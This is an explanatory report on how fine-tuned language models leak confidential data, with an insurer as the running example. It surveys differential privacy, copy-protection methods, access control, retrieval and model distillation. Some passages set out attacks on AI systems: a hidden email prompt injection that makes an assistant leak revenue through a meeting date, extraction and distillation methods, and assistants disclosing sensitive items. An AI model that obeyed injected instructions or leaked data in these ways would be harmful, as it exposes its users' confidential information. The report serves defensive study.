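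Storing a separate gradient for each report would take the insurer a lot of memory, because each gradient is as large as the adapter, or as the whole model in full fine-tuning. *PrivMedChat* (2026), a method for training medical chatbots, uses LoRA adapters partly for this reason. Other software computes the gradients' lengths without storing them all. Ullah and colleagues estimate the lengths from random projections, which cut peak memory for the largest layer of a small Llama model by 39 percent compared with a standard version of DP-SGD. Because the estimates can be wrong, their method needs slightly more noise for the same privacy guarantee.

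Small datasets are harder to protect because, with the same σ, averaging over fewer records leaves more noise in each update. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) used about 518,000 sequences of text per step. Even if the insurer used all 5,000 reports in every step, the same σ would leave about 100 times as much noise in the average. Using every report would also remove the benefit of random batches, so the insurer would need a larger σ.

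The insurer has to trust whoever runs the training to clip the gradients and add the noise correctly, though a canary audit may expose a mistake.

### Secrets that appear in many records

The definition protects one record, so its protection depends on what counts as a record. The insurer could treat each report as a record. If claimants have several reports each, it could instead treat all of a claimant's reports as one record and clip their combined gradient, which would protect the claimant.

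A company secret may be spread across many records. Suppose the insurer's confidential rule for settling whiplash claims appears in 20 reports. By a result called group privacy, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records, so the bound for the rule is 20ε. If ε is 1, the bound is 20, which gives practically no protection (see the last row of the table above). To get a bound of 2 for the rule, the insurer would need ε = 0.1 for each report.

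δ grows as well. The general formula multiplies it by (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1), which is about 280 million for 20 records at ε = 1. Starting from δ = 0.00001, the result is far above 1, and the inequality no longer guarantees anything. *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020) applies group privacy to people who contributed several sentences but leaves δ unchanged, a shortcut that is valid only when δ is 0.

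Personal information can also span several records. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) points out that text can reveal things about people who contributed no data. For example, a doctor's disciplinary record might appear in six claimants' files. Differential privacy would protect the doctor only as well as leaving out one claimant's file would, and the other five files would still mention the doctor.

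*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) proposes a guarantee that protects the secret text itself rather than the whole record. An attacker should be unable to tell whether the model trained on the secret or on a mask in its place. A group version covers secrets that appear several times. This approach suits passwords and policy numbers, but it would be hard to mark every passage that hints at a settlement rule.

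DP researchers generally want models to learn facts that many records share. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *ContinuousBench* that a fact found in hundreds of independent records is knowledge about the population, and that no reasonable version of DP should erase it. That is sensible for medical research, but the insurer's trade secret may be a fact of this kind.

### What private training costs in accuracy

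VaultGemma, a Google model with 1 billion parameters, shows how pretraining a model entirely with DP can reduce its accuracy. Sinha and colleagues trained it on 2,048 processors with ε at most 2, protecting each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It scored 11.2 percent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8 percent for the non-private Gemma 3 1B. On a set of easy science questions, the scores were 51.8 and 71.3 percent. Some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 recipe and data. Google describes VaultGemma's usefulness as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

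The team then gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and detected no memorisation in its continuations. They detected some in every non-private Gemma model they compared. However, the formal guarantee is weaker for repeated text. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record, so the bound for a short document could be 14 instead of 2.

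Private fine-tuning can reduce a model's performance much less. Ullah and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 1B with a privacy guarantee for each training example. These are their results for standard DP-SGD.

| Task | No privacy | ε = 9 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying BBC news articles, accuracy | 95.20% | 96.33% | 94.06% |
| Summarising legislation, word overlap with a reference summary | 0.493 | 0.488 | 0.483 |
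| Answering questions, exact matches | 61.06% | 61.44% | 61.35% |

On the news articles, accuracy fell to about 67 percent at ε = 0.7. At the looser limits, privacy barely reduced performance, but these tasks mostly require the model to work with text it is given. Liu and colleagues object that base models can nearly solve many standard tests without further training, so a high score doesn't show that private training taught the model anything.

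Their own test requires the model to learn new facts. They invented a world of fictional creatures, described it in about 200,000 records, and asked about facts that each appeared in about 200 of them. Ordinary training on these records raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model from 1.1 to 96.4 percent. With direct private fine-tuning, accuracy remained far lower, even at ε = 100. The private runs also took about 5.3 times as much computation.

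Models trained with DP may also state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned adapters for GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles, with and without DP protection for 512-token sequences. When the models wrote about recent AI products, an automated checker found support for 37.7 percent of claims after training without DP and 31.6 percent after training with DP at ε = 8. The base model, which had never been trained on the articles, scored 32.9 percent. The private model had learned to write such articles, but it filled them with invented details instead of omitting facts it had not learned.

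Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise flattens the model's predictions, moving probability from the right token to wrong ones. In a smaller experiment with made-up capital cities, GPT-2 learned none of the facts at ε = 13 or below, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 training passes. The noise could protect the insurer's settlement rule better than the group privacy guarantee implies, but only because the model would fail to learn the rule.

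If the insurer wants a model that turns the facts in a prompt into a well-organised draft, private fine-tuning is worth trying. Private training looks like a poor way to teach the model confidential rules, but the insurer could supply those through retrieval when the model needs them. Researchers are looking for ways to reduce the damage from private training. *DP-SelFT* (2026), for example, chooses which layers to train.

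### Synthetic records

DP could also help an organisation that does not want to send its records to an outside training provider. The insurer could train a text generator with DP on its own machines, use it to write artificial reports, and upload only those. The provider could then use the artificial reports in any way without weakening the original guarantee, because DP is invariant to post-processing.

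Private generators learn style much better than facts. In the test with fictional creatures, a model trained on non-private synthetic text answered 92.5 percent of questions correctly. With private synthetic text, accuracy was under 14 percent at ε = 100 and under 5 percent at ε = 10. Overall similarity to the original text fell only from 0.83 to 0.73 at ε = 10. An insurer that checked only whether the artificial reports looked realistic could therefore easily miss the loss of factual accuracy.

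Results on real news were a little better. Accuracy was 14.1 percent without training, 65.5 percent with non-private synthetic text, and at most 26 percent with private text at ε = 100.

Another method, Private Evolution, avoids training the generator. An existing model generates texts, a DP comparison with the private records selects the closest ones, and the model writes variations of those. The method is limited to what the model has already learned, and on the fictional creatures it did no better than an untrained model. *DP-RFT* (2026) uses the private records to score the generator's outputs during reinforcement learning, without giving the generator any individual record. The resulting text was more useful than Private Evolution's, but this does not show that DP-RFT can teach the generator new facts.

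Private synthetic reports could therefore help test software or teach a model the format of a claims report, but they are unlikely to pass on much of the insurer's expertise.

### Near access-freeness

Near access-freeness (NAF) comes from copyright law, where a claim of copying usually requires that the defendant had access to the work. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" one that never had access to a particular work. In a common version of the definition, for every prompt x and output y,

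p(y | x) ≤ e^k × safe(y | x)

If k is small, the model is hardly more likely to produce the protected text than a model that never saw it.

For the insurer, an engineer would split the reports in half and fine-tune a separate model on each half. Ms Keller's report is in only one half, so the other model is safe for her. Software then combines the two models' predictions for each token, giving weight only to tokens that both models predict.

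*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) improves this combination with a method called SCP-Δr. The paper illustrates the problem with a ten-token vocabulary. Model p has memorised that token 0 comes next, while model q gives all ten tokens equal probability.

| | Token 0 | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
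| Probability in p | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Probability in q | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Older method: smaller probability, rescaled | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Relative probability in p | 58 | 0.64 |
| Relative probability in q | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller relative probability, rescaled | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The older method takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each token, which is 0.10 for token 0 and 0.01 for each of the others. These add up to 0.19. Dividing by 0.19 so that they sum to 1 gives token 0 a probability of 0.53, more than five times its probability under the safe model. This happens because p puts so much probability on the memorised token that little is left for the others.

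SCP-Δr first divides each probability by the model's typical probability, the geometric mean over all tokens. For p this is 0.0157, so token 0 becomes 58 and the others 0.64. For q, every token becomes 1. SCP-Δr then takes the smaller of the two values for each token, which is 1 for token 0 and 0.64 for each of the others. These total about 6.7, and dividing by that total gives token 0 a probability of only 0.15.

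A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and fine-tuning slightly shifts the probabilities of most of them. SCP-Δr therefore adds a smoothing step before it compares the two models. In each model it keeps the ten tokens with the highest values of

p(y) × log(relative probability in p / relative probability in the base model)

and resets all the others to the base model's relative probabilities. If the base model in the example had no preference and the method kept one token, token 0 would end up at 0.14. Smoothing matters more in real models, where it removes thousands of small differences. On a dataset of mathematics abstracts, 99 percent of the values of k were at most about 0.004, compared with 11.6 for the older method, although the two methods measure distance differently.

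#### Extraction tests

Segal and colleagues mostly tested LLaMA2-7B, with 3,000 training examples in each half and up to 50 passes to encourage memorisation. They used StarCoder-7B for the code test.

| Test | No protection | Older method | SCP-Δr | Data not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average exposure of canaries | 28 bits | 8.8 bits | 1.4 bits | 1.4 bits |
| Ten-digit ID numbers recovered in full | 73% | 15% | Under 0.1% | Almost 0% |
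| Next tokens guessed, mathematics abstracts | 84% | 69% | 46% | 38% |
| Next tokens guessed, stories | 92% | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| Next tokens guessed, code | 84% | 76% | 60% | 51% |

Protection was excellent for random secrets but weaker for ordinary text, where an attacker could still guess more tokens than in text the model had not been trained on. In a separate test with LoRA adapters, the attacker recovered an average of 9.8 digits of each ID number without protection and 0.4 with it.

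Accuracy on new text did not fall. For mathematics abstracts, it was 50 percent with SCP-Δr and 47 percent without protection. However, the unprotected model had trained on only half of the data, so the comparison does not show how much better a single model trained on all of it would have been. This matters to an insurer with only 5,000 reports.

#### Assumptions and serving cost

The guarantee assumes that each secret, or anything equivalent to it, appears in only one half of the data. The insurer could put all of a claimant's documents in the same half, but a settlement rule that appears throughout the archive would be in both. Both models would be more likely to produce it, so taking the smaller value would not remove it. Segal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which similar methods still worked when up to a third of the data overlapped, but that result is not part of the proof.

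The bound also holds only if the attacker is limited to black-box access. A thief who stole the two adapters could run either one without the combining step and attack it like any unprotected model. The argument that the bound limits extraction relies on a theory of the best possible membership test, and that theory holds only under certain conditions.

Each bound applies to one next token, so the permitted factors multiply over a long answer. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy NAF and still enable word-for-word copying. NAF gives no general guarantee when a user sends many prompts, or when a prompt draws on ideas from the protected work. Someone who knows part of a claims report could easily write a prompt of the second kind.

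The server has to run both fine-tuned models and the base model to produce each token. They can run in parallel, and Segal and colleagues expect only a modest delay but did not measure it. Training takes about as much compute as usual because each model is trained on half the data. The insurer would also need access to the models' full predictions, so it could not add SCP-Δr to a closed service that returns only text.

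### Choosing a guarantee for a particular secret

The table applies both guarantees to the insurer, assuming DP with ε = 1 for each report and a negligible δ.

| Situation | DP | SCP-Δr |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis in one report | Even odds that the report was used rise to at most 73% | Limits what the answers reveal, under the assumptions above |
| A settlement rule in 20 reports | No useful guarantee | No guarantee unless all 20 are in the same half |
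| Thousands of queries | Same limit | No overall limit |
| Theft of the adapter files | Same limit | No guarantee |
| A training provider that reads the uploaded reports | No protection | No protection |

DP offers the stronger guarantee for personal details, but with only 5,000 reports, the resulting model may not be worth using. SCP-Δr is more practical if the insurer runs the model itself and can keep the adapter files safe. Neither can guarantee that a rule reflected throughout the archive will stay secret. If revealing that rule would be disastrous, the insurer should keep it out of the training data.

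## Employees who can learn from the model what they may not read

Suppose the insurer wants one model to help every department, so it adds medical reports, fraud investigations and pay records to the claims reports in its training set. On the company's file server, each document has an access control list (ACL) of the people and groups who may read it. The trained model has no such lists and uses the same weights to answer everyone. A claims clerk who asks why a claim is still unpaid could get an answer that mentions a fraud investigation the clerk is not allowed to read.

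*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) warns that access controls can "completely break down" in a model like this. The clerk doesn't have to attack the model, or even want the information, to receive it. An output filter is little help because it can't identify which training documents an answer came from.

### A rule for who may use the model

*Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar case. A company fine-tunes a model on data that includes its pay policies, then lets Bob, who doesn't work in human resources, use it. Bob may learn the policies by asking the model, even if it never repeats a document word for word. The usual defences, such as removing names or training with differential privacy, make this less likely but can't rule it out.

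They instead propose a strict rule that lets a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training set. The rule works no matter how much the model memorises, because its users are already allowed to read those documents.

To apply it, software has to find a group of people and a set of documents such that everyone in the group may read everything in the set. This is easy if an administrator names the users, since the software just drops any document that one of them can't read. Otherwise, Bhatt and colleagues suggest maximising the number of people multiplied by the number of documents. An exact search can take too long in a large company, so they use a shortcut that takes each distinct ACL in turn, collects all the documents that everyone on the list may read, and adds anyone else who may read them all.

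Suppose the insurer has 260 employees and 10,000 documents, with these permissions:

| Training data | People who may read all of it | Documents | People × documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reports | 250 | 5,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Claims and medical reports | 50 | 8,000 | 400,000 |
| Claims reports, medical reports and fraud investigations | 20 | 9,000 | 180,000 |
| Pay records | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
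| Everything | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

With the shortcut, the model would be trained on the claims reports, which are half the documents, and 96 percent of the staff could use it. A model for all 260 people could be trained only on material like the staff handbook, and on none of these documents.

### How much data the rule leaves

The rule works well in this example because many people share the same permissions. Suppose instead that each of 200 clerks handled 25 claims, and that only one manager and the clerk who handled a claim may read its report. No two clerks can read the same report, so the model with the largest permitted training set would serve only the manager. The shortcut would miss that model because no report's ACL lists only the manager. It would instead select a model for the manager and one clerk, trained on 25 reports, far fewer than fine-tuning typically needs.

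Bhatt and colleagues argue that their shortcut suits companies where a few groups control access to many documents, but they give no figures for how much data remains usable at a real company. Their employer, Microsoft, sells a service based on it called Copilot Tuning, which trains models on a company's own SharePoint files. According to Microsoft's instructions, the person training the model chooses the files and the groups that will use the model. The software then excludes files those groups can't read and suggests other groups that would let it include more.

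*Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning* (Chandra, 2025) names several pilot customers, including the accounting firm Ernst & Young, the law firm McCarthy Tétrault and the farm cooperative Land O'Lakes. In their statements, the three praise the results but don't say how many files the check excluded. The service therefore shows that the rule is practical for some companies, but not how many would have enough data left.

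### One adapter for each kind of access

To keep using restricted documents, an insurer could train a separate adapter on each kind and load only those a user is entitled to. In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with text from 21 websites, each representing one access group. For each query, their software used the most relevant adapter the user was allowed to access.

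They gave the model the first half of a training document and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a perfect prediction scores 1.

| Base model | Right adapter off limits | Best adapter, full access | Best two averaged | Best three averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 16.1 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 68.0 | 3.1 | 588 | 1,456 |
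| Llama-2-7B | 15.2 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 25.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 1.9 | 34.8 | 43.0 |

Withholding the right adapter made the text much harder to predict, as it should. But averaging two adapters hurt three of the four models more than withholding the right one did. Mixing may work better for questions that no single adapter covers, as earlier research found. Still, these results are discouraging for a fraud investigator who needs the model to connect a medical report with an old investigation.

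Other attempts to combine adapters have had limited success. *SecureLLM* (2024) reports that existing fine-tuning methods failed when a user's rights spanned several datasets. Its own methods did much better, but on the narrow task of turning questions into database queries. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) tried a more elaborate way of averaging adapters for Llama 3.1 8B. It did no better than ordinary averaging, and with either method the model answered only about 0.5 percent of a set of factual questions correctly. They also warn that their system does not provide strict isolation.

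The insurer could avoid mixing by training one adapter for each combination of rights. With ten access labels, such as "medical" or "pay", each label is either included or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. At 84 megabytes each, the adapters would take up only 86 gigabytes, but training them would cost about $320,000, based on the earlier estimate of $20,000 for 64. Each label appears in 512 combinations, so correcting a single document could require retraining 512 adapters. With 20 labels, there would be more than a million combinations. The insurer would need adapters only for the combinations its employees have, which number at most 260, but it would have to train another whenever someone received a new combination.

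The software that chooses between adapters must also be reliable. *AC-LoRA* selects adapters by the user's permissions and their similarity to the question, and *Secure LLM inference* (Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues at IBM) describes a comparable system. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) unlocks adapters with secret keys. The paper acknowledges that this method controls which adapter answers but not what the adapter has learned, and that it doesn't protect against a stolen key.

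### Training the model to refuse

Keeping one model and teaching it whom to refuse would be simpler. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues add subtle signals to each query depending on who sent it, and train the model to give sensitive answers only when the signal shows that the user is authorised. The restricted information stays in the weights, so it is protected only if the model refuses every unauthorised request for it.

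Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, measured how often models correctly answer or refuse database requests based on the user's role. They took two collections of questions about databases, defined four roles with different rights for each database, and used a program to determine which requests each role could make. After training on the first collection, Mistral-7B refused 93 percent of forbidden requests in new tests from it. On the second collection it refused only 81 percent, and 44 percent of its refusals were of requests it should have answered.

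Having a second model check each query worked better on the unfamiliar collection but performed poorly with long access policies. In one such setup, the F1 score for refusals fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones. Klisura and colleagues conclude that sensitive data still needs an independent check.

A database can provide that check because it can block a forbidden query even if the model writes one. Refusing early then mostly saves time and computing. The insurer's fine-tuned model has no such check, because the clerk can get facts stored in its weights directly from the model.

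### Looking documents up instead

Retrieval avoids this problem by keeping restricted facts out of the weights. When the clerk asks a question, the software searches only the documents the clerk may read and pastes the most relevant passages into the prompt. An investigator who asks the same question can get a fuller answer from the same model. The insurer doesn't need a separate model for each combination of access rights, because the software checks each user's rights when they ask.

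The software has to check which documents an employee may read before it searches them. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) describes an argument that systems which search first and filter afterwards inevitably expose restricted text to parts of the software that shouldn't have it. But fast search indexes can miss relevant documents when the software restricts them to the subset an employee may read.

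Pay records in a database need finer checks. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) proposes separate checks, all made outside the language model, on the person a question is about, the type of data and the individual fields. The timing of the checks also matters. If a clerk asks about "Schmidt's disciplinary case" and the system offers a choice of two Schmidts who have one before checking the clerk's access, it has already revealed that both have disciplinary cases.

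The tradeoff is that retrieval can leave a model less capable than fine-tuning would, as C3 AI's coding tests showed. Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning teaches a model specialist knowledge more effectively and allows shorter, cheaper prompts, though Microsoft has an interest in selling fine-tuning. Retrieval also supplies only a few passages at a time, so it is a poor way to learn a pattern that runs through 1,000 fraud investigations.

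The insurer can combine fine-tuning and retrieval. It could fine-tune a model on the claims reports that 250 people are allowed to read, to teach it how to write a report, and use retrieval for medical reports and investigations. The ten people in human resources who aren't allowed to read claims reports would use the base model.

### How retrieved documents still leak

Checking the permissions of the person asking doesn't prevent the answer from reaching someone who lacks them. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. The email contains hidden instructions for her AI assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. Alice is allowed to see the revenue, so the assistant retrieves it, finds that it is $7 million and drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Alice has no reason to be suspicious, even if she reads the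 draft carefully.

Their solution is to let the assistant use a retrieved document only if everyone who will see the output is allowed to read it. If Bob isn't, the assistant must leave the document out or ask Alice for permission to use it, and asking would probably alert her to the trick. The rule also applies to fine-tuned models, so if Bob works for another company, the assistant has to use a general-purpose model.

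Assistants also disclose too much when nobody is attacking them. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 office scenarios in which an assistant finds information for its user and sends a message to someone else. Most tests used four items the recipient needed and four the recipient shouldn't see. The user had access to all eight, so checking only the user's permissions would not have prevented a leak.

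| Model | Scenarios with at least one leak | Sensitive items disclosed | Needed items conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least of the nine models tested, but it left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Messages to superiors leaked more than messages to subordinates. The share of scenarios with a leak nearly doubled when users listed the sources GPT-5 should consult without first removing sensitive ones. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones, perhaps because they found more sensitive details in long documents.

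GPT-5 leaked sensitive information in 27.8 percent of scenarios, and telling it to withhold such information reduced that to 21.3 percent. The instruction also reduced the share of needed items it conveyed from 93 to 81 percent. The scenarios were artificial, and the results were judged by another model, whose judgments matched people's 83 to 91 percent of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better or worse.

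Checking the recipient's permissions would prevent many of these leaks, but it would also block useful messages. If a meeting transcript contains the delivery date a customer needs and the lowest price the company would accept, a rule that applies to whole documents has to withhold the date along with the price.

A model can still leak facts from documents when a filter stops it from copying their text. In a test reported in *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a filter stopped Qwen3-8B from copying any run of 20 tokens from retrieved documents. An attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3 percent of the hidden facts. Only 21 of the 118 studies of retrieval defences reviewed in the paper mainly measured whether protected content got out, so claims that a retrieval product is "protected" need checking.

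All these checks also depend on correct permissions. Bhatt and colleagues warn that ACLs can be wrong, and cite a November 2024 report that Microsoft Copilot customers had found the tool could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails.

### When an employee changes role or a document becomes restricted

If an investigator moves to the claims department and loses the right to read fraud files, the company can adjust fairly easily, provided it has kept the models or documents separate. It is harder to adjust when access to a document changes after training. An insurer may train a model on a claim that looks routine, then start investigating it a month later, so that clerks are no longer allowed to read the claim report.

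| Approach | An investigator moves to claims | A claims report becomes a fraud file |
|---|---|---|
| One model under the strict rule | Remove the investigator if the training set includes fraud files | Withdraw the model from the clerks, or retrain it without the report |
| One adapter per label | Withdraw the fraud adapter | Retrain the claims adapter |
| One adapter for each combination of ten labels | Assign a different adapter | Retrain up to 256 adapters, those with claims but not fraud |
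| Refusal training | Change the role shown to the model | Change the policy and rely on the model to follow it |
| Retrieval | Change the investigator's permissions | Change the report's permissions |

Bhatt and colleagues leave changing permissions to future work, and Copilot Tuning handles them only partly. Microsoft lets administrators remove a published model or change which groups may use it. But the service records permissions during training and works from a copy of the files that it doesn't update. Microsoft warns that data loss prevention rules on the original files don't apply to this copy. The owner of a tuned assistant can also change who may use it at any time. This would break the strict rule if the new users couldn't read the training files and nobody checked again. Microsoft advises customers to treat each model as a copy of its training data.

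With retrieval, the new permissions can take effect at the next question if the search index uses the current ACLs. Deleting a document is less reliable. Liu and colleagues describe research showing that some indexes mark its embedding as deleted but keep it until somebody rebuilds the index. Anyone who can read the index files may be able to reconstruct part of the text from the embedding, so the insurer should rebuild the index after removing anything sensitive.

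## Copying a model through its answers

Anyone who can query the insurer's model can try to copy its abilities as well as extract facts from it. An adjuster about to join a rival could send it thousands of questions, save the answers and train another model on them. This is called model copying, distillation or model extraction, and it doesn't require the original weights. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. It becomes a security problem when someone distils another company's model without permission.

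### From questions to a second model

The adjuster would work in four steps:

1. Choose questions. These could be invented claims, or questions that another model writes. Some methods build each new question from the previous answer.
2. Send the questions and save the answers.
3. Fine-tune an open-weight model on the pairs, usually with SFT.
4. Give both models new questions and compare the results.

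Collecting the answers is cheap. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100. Processing the questions would add a little to that, and training an adapter perhaps a few hundred dollars. A person asking one question a minute for eight hours a day would need about 21 working days, but a script could finish overnight.

### Ability, style and weights

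A copy can match the original's ability, getting the same tasks right, or imitate only its style. A copy of an insurer's model that imitates only the style might write a claims report with the insurer's headings and tone but the wrong settlement. The copier doesn't need to recover any of the original's weights in either case.

Recovering a model's weights is a separate kind of attack. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a study of copying models that grade other models' work, calls it component extraction. The best-known case targets the last step of a language model's computation, which multiplies a list of d numbers by a matrix W to give each token in the vocabulary a score. W has one row per token, so a full list of scores has tens of thousands of entries, but every such list is W times a list of only d numbers. An attacker who collects more than d full lists can therefore work out d, and then W, apart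 from an unknown d by d transformation.

In 2024 Carlini and another group of colleagues did this to two small OpenAI production models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They reconstructed the scores from token probabilities and a setting that let customers make chosen tokens more likely. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack did not recover the other layers, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still describes the result as partial extraction. The attack would reveal nothing new about the insurer's model, because its last layer comes unchanged from a base model that anyone can download.

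### Copying on an industrial scale

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. At the price and answer length assumed above, 16 million answers would cost $160,000.

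The laboratories mostly wanted to copy Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can supply the reward for reinforcement learning, and asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished responses. Proxy services that resell access to Claude ran the accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers.

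Anthropic identified the laboratories from network addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata. Its evidence looks strongest for MiniMax, because Anthropic caught that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that none of the three companies immediately answered a request for comment.

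In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. By September the figure for Alibaba was over 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two periods overlap, so the totals should not be added together. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused seven laboratories.

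China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and said distillation is common practice worldwide, including in the United States (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The technique is common, but that would not explain thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic is both the alleged victim and the main source of the evidence, and it uses the case to argue for export controls. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI supports Anthropic's account and names six companies, but it is careless with dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both were released later.

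All of these targets were general-purpose models, not enterprise ones. The campaigns show that well-funded companies think copying is worth the trouble, but they are weak evidence of the risk to an internal drafting tool, because the insurer decides who gets an account, whereas an outsider can buy access to Claude. A company that sells access to its specialist model is in a position much more like Anthropic's.

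### How much ability the answers carry

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest comparison of copying methods. It tested six attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, with 1,000 questions each. Every copy started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a rank-16 adapter. The study measured accuracy on six public tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, and how closely the copy's answers resembled the original's, on a scale where unrelated text scores about 0 and identical text scores 1.

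| Attack | How it trains the copy | Average accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | On the answers as they are | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| SODA | As SeqKD, then to prefer the original's answers to its own | 61.1% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | On the bare answer, with the rest removed | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | On answers to questions that build on earlier answers | 59.1% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | By repeatedly comparing its own attempts with the answers | 57.4% | 0.289 |
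| GAD | To fool a program that tells the two models apart | 55.8% | 0.148 |

Model Leeching matched the best accuracy while sounding almost nothing like the original, so style is a poor guide to ability.

Much of this accuracy may come from the starting model, which was already a capable chatbot. Liu and colleagues don't report its score on the six tests, which is a serious gap. The copies made by four of the attacks scored between 59.9 and 61.7 percent after only 100 questions, and between 56.3 and 61.4 percent after 10,000. If the answers were transferring much ability, 100 times as many should have raised the scores.

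Meta's published results for the starting model are consistent with this. The model scored 69.4 percent on MMLU, the knowledge test, and 84.5 percent on GSM8K, the arithmetic test. The best copies after 1,000 questions scored 63.4 and 86.1 percent. Meta used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the copies may well have gained a little arithmetic and lost some general knowledge. Training on more answers could also make the copy's writing more repetitive. With SeqKD, the share of repeated four-word sequences rose from 12 percent after 100 questions to 46 percent after 10,000.

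None of this shows that the insurer's model would be hard to copy. An open-weight model has already learned school arithmetic, but it has never seen how this insurer settles whiplash claims, so there is much more for the answers to teach it. A better measure would be the share of the original's advantage that the copy acquires:

share copied = (copy − starting model) / (original − starting model)

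Suppose that, on held-back claims, the base model agrees with the insurer's adjusters about who was at fault 50 percent of the time, the insurer's model 80 percent and the copy 71 percent. The insurer's training added 30 percentage points, and the copier has acquired 21 of them, or 70 percent.

Research on specialist subjects comes closer to this, but how well answers transfer skill learned from confidential records remains largely unmeasured. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) found that safety behaviour collapsed in copies of medical models made using only harmless questions. A copy of an insurer's model may therefore answer users whom the original was trained to refuse. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) tested copying in medicine, finance and law, but they copied GPT-4.1 and used public tests.

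A copy can also reveal records from the original model's training data. When Mitchell and colleagues trained a second model on text generated by an original model, they could still identify some of the canaries, test records planted in the original's training data.

### Spotting a copier from the questions

One question from a copier usually looks harmless, so detectors examine many at once. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each question into an embedding and compare recent questions with past ordinary ones. Their score, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is in simplified form

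MMD² = similarity within the new group + similarity within the ordinary group − 2 × similarity between the groups

where each similarity is an average over pairs of questions. If all three averages are 0.4, the score is 0. If the new questions resemble one another at 0.5 but resemble ordinary ones at only 0.3, it is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.3. The owner sets the alarm level by comparing groups of ordinary questions with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

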